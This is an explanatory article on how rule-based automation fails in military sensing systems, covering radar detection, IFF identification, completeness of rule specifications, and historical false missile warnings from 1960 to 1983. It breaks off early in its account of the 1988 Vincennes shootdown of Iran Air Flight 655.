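# How rule-based automation fails in military sensing systems

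## How rules turn sensor readings into warnings and targets

Armed forces use radars, satellites and radio receivers to detect aircraft, missiles and drones, and connect these sensors to computers that classify the detections. The computers mostly do this with rules, which are fixed instructions that turn particular sensor or message values into a label, a message or an action. For example, a rule might label an object hostile if it is fast and sends no friendly reply. Engineers write such rules years before a crew depends on them, and the crew mostly sees only the results. Since 1960, such systems have produced false warnings of missile attack, and crews using them have shot down airliners and allied aircraft.

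Rules can fail in two basic ways. An incomplete rule set gives no defined or sensible result for some situation that can occur. A mis-specified rule gives the wrong result because its criteria or assumptions do not match real conditions. The two failures are easy to confuse after an accident, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### From echo to track

Suppose a friendly fighter flying home is 80 km from a surface-to-air missile battery. The battery's radar sends a pulse, and about half a millisecond later a faint echo comes back, mixed with the receiver's own noise. To separate the two, the computer applies a detection threshold. It counts anything stronger than a set level as a detection and discards the rest.

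In the textbook case of a single pulse in ordinary receiver noise, the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold is e^(−T), where T is the threshold divided by the average noise power. With T at 13.8, the chance is one in a million, so a radar that tests a million small cells of sky every second would report about one false detection per second. Raising T to 18.4 reduces false detections to roughly one every hundred seconds, but the radar then misses an echo measuring 16 times the average noise power, which it would have detected at the lower threshold.

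Whoever sets the level has to decide which error does more harm. The same trade-off arises later, in the decision to launch. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, give rough estimates that holding fire against an incoming missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would lead to fewer than ten. A designer who considered only those numbers would strongly favour shooting, but how often each situation arises also matters, and in many wars friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

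When several detections line up, the computer treats them as one object and opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and label. From the last position and speed, it calculates where the next echo should appear and sets a small region around that point, called the range gate. It ignores echoes outside the gate. At 300 metres per second, the fighter covers 3 km in the ten seconds between radar sweeps. If the pilot makes a 2 g turn in that time, the aircraft ends up about 1 km from the calculated point, outside a gate with a radius of half a kilometre. A wider gate would catch the turn but would also let in the wingman's echo.

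The next step is correlation, which means deciding whether reports from different sensors or moments belong to the same object. A simple rule merges two reports if they lie close together and move alike. If a second radar is slightly misaligned, it may place the fighter a kilometre from where the first radar does, and the network then records two aircraft instead of one. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes a worse problem. An AWACS, a large aircraft carrying a surveillance radar, can sometimes track a plane from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, and few people would dispute labelling that track "enemy". But the plane's echo can merge with that of a nearby friendly aircraft, or disappear behind a mountain. When a distinct echo reappears, it doesn't show which airfield the plane came from, so any label the computer carries over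 from before the gap is a guess.

### What kind of object, and whose

Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, based mainly on its speed, height and flight path. The radar echo can also help identify a jet, because the spinning blades inside its engine shift the frequency of the reflected waves slightly, in a pattern characteristic of that engine. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that this method identifies the engine, not the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use the same engine. The method also requires the radar to have a line of sight into the engine. A typical radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is therefore some 300 metres long, which is too long to show an aircraft's shape.

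Determining whether an aircraft is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown is a separate task, which engineers call identification. The main tool is IFF, identification friend or foe. An interrogator at the battery sends a coded radio question, and a working friendly transponder (a radio set that replies automatically) answers it. In an early attempt in 1939, the US Navy mounted metal rods on a pole on top of a destroyer and turned them with a motor, so that the ship's radar echo pulsed in a recognisable way. This worked, but any enemy could have copied it, so modern systems rely on codes. Mode 5, the successor to the military Mode 4, encrypts both the question and the reply, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a fiscal 2013 review by the Pentagon's operational test office.

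A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be an enemy, its transponder may have broken, or battle damage may have cut the power. The pilot may also have selected the wrong code or still be using an expired one, according to a volunteer-written page on Fandom, a weak source, though the mechanism is hardly in dispute. Ordinary airliners lack the equipment to answer encrypted military interrogations. The fault may also lie with the interrogator. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* reports that joint tests in fiscal 2014 revealed deficiencies during interrogation with Patriot and with Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system. The details are in a classified assessment, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the deficiencies were.

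Procedures can remove some of these causes, but a missing reply will always have more than one possible explanation. In late 2001 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior US military body, called for stronger Mode 4 procedures. The ALSA Center then published *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a common manual for the Army, Marines, Navy and Air Force.

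A rule that treats every aircraft that fails to reply as hostile could be tolerable in one war and deadly in another, depending on what share of the aircraft are friendly. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly and 10 are hostile, and that 2% of the friendly ones fail to reply. About 20 friendly aircraft and all 10 hostile ones are then silent, so a crew that fires on silence alone hits a friendly aircraft two times out of three. With 500 aircraft on each side, the same failure rate gives 10 silent friendly aircraft and 500 silent hostile ones, so a silent aircraft is hostile 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the Office of Technology Assessment makes the same argument without numbers. It says that where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, a random unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, and its failure to reply probably does not justify firing.

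Planners also base rules on location. They reserve strips of airspace for missiles, keep friendly aircraft out, and let crews treat anything that enters as hostile. Friendly pilots cross these strips through undefended corridors. Because an enemy can watch where friendly aircraft go, planners have to move the corridors often, and each move risks leaving someone with the old coordinates.

### Messages, displays and the decision to fire

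Once the fighter's track has a label, the battery shares both with other units over a data link, a radio network such as Link 16. A unit 100 km away receives "unknown" or "hostile" with a position and a speed, but usually can't inspect the radar echoes behind them. Patriot batteries of the early 1990s depended on these messages because they could not positively establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile and had to get that identification from higher headquarters. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that in a large battle the messages could saturate the networks and arrive late.

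The operator's screen now shows the fighter as a symbol whose shape indicates its label. Further rules rank the tracks by threat, work out which ones the battery can reach, and recommend which one to engage next. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when a person orders it to, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. A psychologist and former air-defence officer, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), calls Patriot's semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk, but the automatic mode a significant jump.

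Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which can also be automatic or manual. When engagement is semi-automatic and identification is automatic, a person gives the order to fire, but the system has already used rules to identify the target.

The operator also has very little time to use the veto. The MIT slides give a flight time of six to seven minutes for the Iraqi Al Hussein missile and three to four for the shorter-range Al Samoud. Detection, tracking, labelling and the interceptor's own flight take up part of that time.

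Automation bias means accepting an automated output without the checking that the other available evidence calls for. A crew shows this bias if it fires at a "missile" that the same screen shows flying level at an airliner's speed. Accepting the symbol is not bias if the crew has only that symbol, no second source to check it against and forty seconds to decide. In automatic mode, a biased crew does nothing while the launch goes ahead. Psychologists have run many experiments on automation bias, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory examined the human role in Patriot operations after the system's two friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

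### Five faults behind a wrong label

If the fighter ends up with the wrong label, the cause can be any of five faults, or several at once.

The rules may not cover a situation that arises. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) mentions an aircraft with computerised flight controls in which a mechanical malfunction caused accelerations that nobody had programmed the computer to handle. The aircraft went out of control and crashed.

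A rule's criteria may be too broad, so that it applies where it should not. On another aircraft, a test pilot gave the command to raise the landing gear while the plane was standing on the runway, and the computer raised it. Jaffe and Leveson count this among incomplete requirements. By the two definitions above, it is a mis-specified rule, because the software had a response to the command, but "raise the gear when the pilot commands it" covered too many situations. Whether a rule is incomplete or mis-specified sometimes depends on how it is written down.

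A rule can fail because an assumption behind it has stopped being true, even if the software has not changed. Britain installed air traffic control software that American designers had written for American control centres, where longitude never passes through zero. The computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian, where longitude is zero.

A sound rule can also receive a wrong input or setting. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) describes how, in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor supplied a false climb angle and an automatic function acted on it, forcing the nose down. The equivalents in air defence are an expired IFF code, an outdated air corridor or a radar aligned to the wrong north.

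The last fault can occur without any broken part, when two connected systems hold different data about the same aircraft. For example, headquarters may have labelled a fighter friendly, but the message is stuck in a saturated network and the battery still lists the fighter as unknown. Each computer has applied its rules correctly to the data it holds, so an investigator who tests either one alone will find nothing wrong.

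Hora de Carvalho reports a different scheme, by Skraaning and colleagues, that sorts failures into four groups: failed components, failures that arise between components, designs that do not suit their human users, and slips by people or organisations. This scheme is useful for finding out where an accident began but less useful for deciding which line of a rule to rewrite, so the five faults are worth keeping separate.

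### What a complete set of rules has to cover

Engineers can use a checklist to look for cases the rules don't cover. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, set out criteria for finding errors in the written requirements for software that controls physical processes. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, reports that the original 26 criteria have grown to about 60 and that engineers have used them as checklists on radar and other systems.

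The criteria treat the software as a machine that is always in one of a finite number of states. When an input meets a condition, the machine moves to another state and may produce an output. Each state must have a defined behaviour for every possible input, so if C1, C2, … Cn are the conditions for leaving a state, "C1 or C2 or … or Cn" must always be true (a tautology). There must also be a defined behaviour for when no input arrives within a set time. Finally, the conditions must not conflict, so that the same input in the same state never leads to two different results. The University of Washington's *Whence formulae?*, a lecture slide that summarises the criteria in four lines, lists this last requirement as deterministic behaviour.

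A rule for values above 5 therefore needs a companion for values of 5 or less, and another for no value at all. Jaffe and Leveson express the general form of this requirement in logic, and it fits IFF rather well. The opposite of "a reply arrives and its code is valid" is "no reply arrives, or a reply arrives and its code is invalid". A designer who treats both cases as "no valid reply" loses information that could help identify the aircraft, because answering with yesterday's code is different from not answering.

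Designers must specify timing with the same care. The rule "If there is no reply for ten seconds, mark the track unanswered" is incomplete because it does not define when the ten seconds begin. The starting point has to be something the software can observe, such as the moment the question went out. Designers also have to state how many inputs the system can handle in a given period and what it does beyond that. An Australian bank reportedly lost a lot of money because it had not specified this, and when the central computer could not keep up, its cash machines paid out whether or not the customer had the funds.

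A system can have a rule for a reading and the rule can still be wrong. For six years a computer suppressed the readings that showed a hole in the ozone layer over the South Pole, because its programmers had set it to treat such extreme values as errors.

Jaffe and Leveson acknowledge that a specification can pass the tautology test with as few as two requirements. "Reply means friend, no reply means hostile" would pass because it has no gap and no conflict, but it would be a very poor rule for air defence. They separate internal completeness, which an analyst can check from the document, from external completeness, which depends on the system's purpose and environment. Leveson likewise warns that the robustness criteria do not guarantee that designers have specified every assumption about the environment. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, reduces the problem to two questions, "Have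 you thought of everything?" and, if so, how you know. Even when designers can prove that a design meets its requirements, they may not be able to prove that the requirements are adequate.

### Sixteen cases

A toy system shows both kinds of failure at once. Its four yes/no inputs are whether the object sent a valid IFF reply, is fast, is descending, and is in a safe corridor. These inputs give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible cases, and the designer writes three rules.

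Rule 1: a reply means friend. This covers 8 cases, whatever the other three inputs are. Rule 2: no reply, fast and descending means missile, which covers 2. Rule 3: no reply, in the corridor and not descending means presumed friend, another 2. The eight cases without a reply look like this:

| Fast | Descending | In corridor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | missile (rule 2) |
| yes | yes | no | missile (rule 2) |
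| yes | no | yes | presumed friend (rule 3) |
| yes | no | no | no rule |
| no | yes | yes | no rule |
| no | yes | no | no rule |
| no | no | yes | presumed friend (rule 3) |
| no | no | no | no rule |

Four fairly ordinary cases have no rule. For example, a slow aircraft descending through the corridor without a reply could be a transport with a dead transponder coming in to land. Depending on how the programmer wrote the code, the software might keep an old label, leave the field blank or use a default.

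The rule set fails the completeness criteria because some cases have no result. Adding Rule 4 fixes this by classifying every other case as unknown and alerting the operator. All 16 cases now have a result, no two rules overlap, and the set passes.

The fighter returning home has a failed transponder. It is flying fast and descending towards its base in the safe corridor, where it should be. This case matches the top row of the table, so the rules still label the fighter "missile", as they did before the repair. Rule 4 never applies because rule 2 already covers the case.

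The designer could narrow rule 2 so that it applies only outside the corridor. The system would then label the fighter "unknown", which is better, but it would also label a real missile "unknown" if it came down through the corridor. A fighter that strayed outside the corridor would still be labelled a "missile". Rewording the rules will not fix this, because the fighter and the missile produce the same four inputs, and any rule that uses only those inputs must give both the same label. To tell them apart, the system needs more information, such as the measured speed instead of a yes or no, the shape of the flight path over the last minute, the engine pattern in the echo, or confirmation from an operator who calls the air base.

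More inputs mean more cases to check. Ten yes/no inputs give 1,024 cases and twenty give over a million. Even the toy example has 81 if each of its inputs can also be "not yet known", as it often would be in the first seconds of a track. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017) concludes from this kind of growth that rules are impractical for unmanned combat aircraft, especially since designers cannot imagine every situation in advance, and proposes controllers that learn. Husain worked for a company that develops artificial intelligence, and he and Porter concede that it may be impossible to guarantee what a learning system will do. The growth in cases is also a slightly weaker argument against rules than it seems, because one rule can cover many cases, as rule 1 covers 8 of the 16. As inputs are added, writing the rules may stay manageable for quite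 a while, but checking that each case they cover deserves its label becomes unmanageable.

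## 1960 to 1983: false warnings of missile attack

The networks that the United States and the Soviet Union built to detect nuclear missiles also ran on rules like those in the toy system. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from one country to the other, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning. Infrared satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, later gave 25 to 30 minutes. A radar system for detecting submarine launches gave three to seven minutes.

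American forces planned to act within those minutes. Bombers had to take off before the missiles reached their runways, and the Air Force wanted land-based missiles it could launch within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019). The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included an option to strike first if Washington learned that an attack was coming. The forces were therefore built to respond to a warning, including a false one, before anyone had much time to investigate it.

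### Sensors, command posts and conferences

By 1980 the centre of the American network was NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers analysed the sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and an alternate centre in Maryland. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater reported to the Armed Services Committee that the satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, without going through NORAD's computers.

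The designers wanted two kinds of evidence for any attack, heat detected by a satellite and an echo detected by radar. Suppose each kind of sensor falsely indicates an attack during one hour in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years. This calculation does not hold if both readings pass through one computer that can corrupt them.

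The satellites compared each heat source with stored examples of Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. As with the detection threshold, a rule loose enough to catch every missile also caught many things that weren't missiles. Officers at the four posts conferred by telephone to decide which detections were missiles, starting with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

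In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences, about twelve a day, and 69 about possible threats. Over the eighteen months, they held about two conferences a week on possible threats. Hart and Goldwater list only four threat assessment conferences for the period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

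Secretary of Defense Harold Brown accepted that the machines would sometimes be wrong. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), he advised President Jimmy Carter to tell the public that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The network produced its first well-known false warning just after it began operating. In October 1960, the missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of a missile attack.

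A radar measures distance by timing how long an echo takes to return. The simplest rule matches each echo to the most recent pulse. If a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds, a radio wave can travel 6,000 km and back between pulses, which is far enough for detecting missiles. (This pulse rate is an example, not Thule's actual setting.) The moon is about 385,000 km away, so its echo takes more than two and a half seconds and arrives after the radar has sent 64 further pulses. Measured from the latest pulse, the moon appears to be 385,000 − 64 × 6,000 = 1,000 km away. The rule is mis-specified because it gives a definite distance for every echo, on the assumption that nothing beyond 6,000 km can return one strong enough to detect. A common solution is to vary the time between pulses, which makes the moon's false distance change erratically while a missile's distance stays consistent.

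The warning went from Thule to NORAD, where people quickly understood that it was false, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive mentions no alert actions. Later accounts say that an officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. If so, the most important early evidence came from outside the warning system. The incident is less well documented than the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

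### 9 November 1979: a test attack on the live displays

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Brown's explanation for President Carter. A test scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. A later National Security Archive headline puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they were designed to do with a real one.

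NORAD's staff could not tell at once from the display that it was showing a simulation. NORAD had no safeguard separating testing from live operation. It was developing its new computer system, called 427M, on the equipment in the mountain. It had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear risks, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter in a memo that commanders had ordered no increased alert measures for any nuclear forces. He wrote much closer to the event, but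 he wanted to show that the system had worked. NORAD's own investigation might settle the matter, but it was still classified when the Archive published its collection in 2012.

The direct lines showed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and that the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that this contradicted the warning. Brown wrote that they had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. The figures may differ only because the two accounts measure from different start and end points.

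NORAD was running simulation software to test the 427M computers when part of the simulated attack crossed into the regular warning display, for reasons that nobody could establish. The State Department told NATO allies that the cause was a mistaken transmission of part of a test tape, not an operator's error. A tape may well have been involved, but the declassified records don't support the common story that a careless technician loaded the wrong one. Newspapers printed that story within days, based on Pentagon briefings, and Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, still describes a technician putting a training tape into a computer.

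NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), was even less certain. After four months of tests, he wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure of the device involved, a message generator and recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Labeling the tapes and retraining the technician would be an easy remedy if someone had loaded the wrong tape, but an unexplained leak of test data into the live system calls for separating the two systems.

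Test data passed as real twice more a week before Hartinger wrote in his letter that strict safeguards would now prevent a repetition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, on 5 March, a radar that was not yet in service correlated a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia let test data through as live data. The memos in the file differ on whether the operator there made a mistake or received a wrong instruction from Colorado. This time the testers had warned everyone in advance and kept a telephone line open, so they recognised the errors immediately and no forces reacted.

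### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Within seconds the number rose to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where nobody saw any launches. The SAC duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, less than two minutes after the first false display. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles too, including 220 intercontinental ones that had supposedly already landed.

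The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling such a conference also triggered standing procedures elsewhere. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Secretary of Defense, the president's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

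The alarm began with a test message. NORAD constantly sent these to the other command posts so they could check that the lines were working. Test messages had the same layout as a real attack warning, but with zeros in the fields for the number of attacking missiles.

After the main computer had worked out the message's contents, a communications multiplexer with its own minicomputer formatted the message for the line. According to Pentagon testimony in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), the faulty chip was on the circuit board that connected this minicomputer to the line. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The 2s appeared at random command posts and in random fields, so 000 could become 002 at one post and 200 at another. In the usual binary codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single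 bit (0000 and 0010), so one faulty output would be enough to cause this error.

No later step stopped the message. NORAD did not adequately check that outgoing messages matched what its main computer had composed. The receiving computers treated any number above zero in those fields as missiles, which was reliable only if the number arrived as NORAD had sent it. Because the test message already looked like an attack warning, changing one digit made it a believable one. If tests had used a different layout, the same fault would have produced a garbled test message and probably a call to a repair crew. NORAD's officers couldn't see the error because their own display received correct data by another route.

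Engineers later added two kinds of error check. A parity check adds one bit to a message to make the number of 1s even. If one 0 becomes a 2, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the receiver detects the error. But if two digits change, as in 220 or 2020, the number is even again, and a single parity bit for the whole message doesn't reveal the error. A cyclic redundancy check treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders, which detects nearly all such errors. Both checks have to be calculated before the message reaches the faulty part, because a check calculated afterwards would match the wrong digits.

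A smaller warning had occurred on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. After 3 June, engineers added a program meant to recognise the error, then put the computers back into the same configuration to see whether the error would happen again. It happened again on the afternoon of 6 June. The new program failed to stop the false data, SAC's screen showed about 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

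The incident of 6 June 1980 probably did not lead to a threat assessment conference, although *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists it as a fifth. Hart and Goldwater omit it from their list, and *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says that officers contained the incident below that level.

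The diagnosis of a faulty 46-cent chip was a little less certain than popular accounts suggest. Outside experts thought the chip was very probably to blame, and laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

### What the repairs changed

GAO describes a different remedy for each failure. NORAD responded to the 1979 test data failure by building a separate test site in Colorado Springs for $16 million, so that developers no longer had to test software on the live system. After the false counts of 1980, NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings on the lines with standard communications test messages. New programs checked throughout each message's preparation that the output matched the input. A new screen showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander now had to release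 every outgoing warning.

These repairs were better than replacing the chip alone, because they would also catch similar failures in other components. NORAD relied on its backup computers until 6 November 1980, when Brown approved returning 427M to normal operation.

SAC also changed its rule for alerting the bombers. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert them on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), gives the new condition as either sufficient confidence from NORAD or direct data from the satellites or coastal radars. SAC had treated a late alert as far worse than a false one, but it now accepted a small delay in exchange for fewer false alerts.

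None of this would help when a sensor detected a real object but misjudged it. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine for training. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the predicted landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the impact point turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but wrote that sensor errors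 of this kind could recur because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

### September 1983: five missiles and one officer

The best-known Soviet alarm is harder to document because the account comes mainly from recollections that Stanislav Petrov and his superior Yury Votintsev made public from the 1990s on, not from government memos written at the time. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a satellite warning center south of Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

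The satellites looked for the bright exhaust of American missiles against a dark background at the edge of the Earth. According to the usual explanation, sunlight reflecting off high clouds lined up with a satellite's view and matched this pattern. The rule was mis-specified much like Thule's, because it treated anything with that pattern as a missile. The false detection went from the satellite through the center's computer to Petrov, and an alarm went up the chain of command. Petrov told his superiors that it was false. There is no reliable sign that Soviet nuclear forces reacted. Engineers are said to have dealt with the problem later by comparing the readings with those of another satellite in a different orbit.

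Petrov had much weaker evidence that the warning was false than the Americans had in 1980. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States, so the lack of radar detections meant little in the first minutes. Watchers checking the satellite's picture saw no missile, but the lighting made it hard to be sure. Petrov later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the system because it was new. Both were reasonable grounds for doubt, but neither was a measurement. An attacker might have chosen to begin with five missiles, and the new system might have been right.

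The politics of the time also made the alarm easier to believe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Yuri Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982, feared that the West could destroy the Soviet leadership in a first strike and suspected that it was willing to. Radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. It is unknown whether Petrov's superiors would have waited for that confirmation if he had reported the warning as real, so the evidence does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

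### Testing Brown's assurance

Brown's confidence fits the American cases quite well. In November 1979 and June 1980, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because, as Brown explained, each command post showed the sensor readings on the same boards as the computer's messages. The officers did their job, but an engineering decision made years earlier, to install direct lines from the sensors, made that job manageable. Without those lines, SAC could have checked a message that appeared to come from NORAD only by asking NORAD.

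The June alarms were also unusually easy to recognize as false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons the officers reached that conclusion: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts saw different numbers. If the chip had shown every post the same twenty submarine missiles, only the first reason would have remained. It would probably have been enough, but the officers would have depended on it completely.

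Past success does not prove Brown's "no chance" either. By the time he wrote those words, people had caught all eight American false reports described here, from Thule to 6 June. This count excludes the Soviet training launches of March 1980, which were real. A safeguard that missed 31% of false reports would still catch eight in a row about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The direct sensor lines are a good reason to think that the real rate was far lower, but they don't show that it was zero. Brown himself told Carter that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

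The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, asks what officers would have done if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Wright raises the same possibilities. The Soviet Union was making 50 to 60 test launches a year. If these came at random times, the chance of one falling within a particular half-hour alarm was about one in 320, so that coincidence was fairly unlikely. A crisis is more worrying because it can last for weeks and affects both how people read ambiguous data and how long they feel they can wait.

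How far the June warning travelled is also uncertain. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom phoned again to say that the other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while Kimball and Wright date it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June much better. Gates also blamed exercise tapes, which were part of the November incident, so he may have merged the two events. If his account is broadly right, the human safeguard stopped the false report before it reached Carter.

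People could also mistake a real attack for a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began during it. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. In a State Department (1979) memo, the Soviet-affairs adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Officers who dismiss twelve harmless reports a day become skilled at dismissing them, and this habit becomes dangerous when a report is true.

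GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, while Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. The senators have stronger evidence on the risk of a launch, because senior leaders would have had to take many further steps and starting bomber engines is reversible. But Soviet intelligence could observe some of the alert actions, and Brown's assurance did not cover how Soviet officers would interpret them. When reporters asked whether an American alert might trigger a Soviet one, a Pentagon official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

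During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. The National Security Archive suggests that this design may have reduced human safeguards to a minimum.

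## 1988: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at what its crew took for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. In 1979 and 1980, officers had recognised false missile warnings by comparing them with direct sensor readings. The Vincennes crew also had sensor readings that were mostly right, but they acted on an interpretation that contradicted those readings.

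The Aegis computers aboard Vincennes taped the radar measurements and many of the operators' actions. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators combined the tapes with testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). They could not recover what the captain and his closest advisers had done at their own consoles, and did not have the airliner's flight recorders. According to Dotterway's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), nobody recorded what the crew said on the ship's internal voice circuits either.

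### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked ships in the Gulf. After an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the US revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In the days before 3 July 1988, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and military aircraft, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the American 4 July holiday.

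At 10:13 that morning, local time, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a course towards both ships. The times below are approximate, and the distances are from Vincennes in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
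| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Vincennes's radar detects the airliner |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew challenges an Iranian patrol plane to the west, which answers |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning to the airliner |
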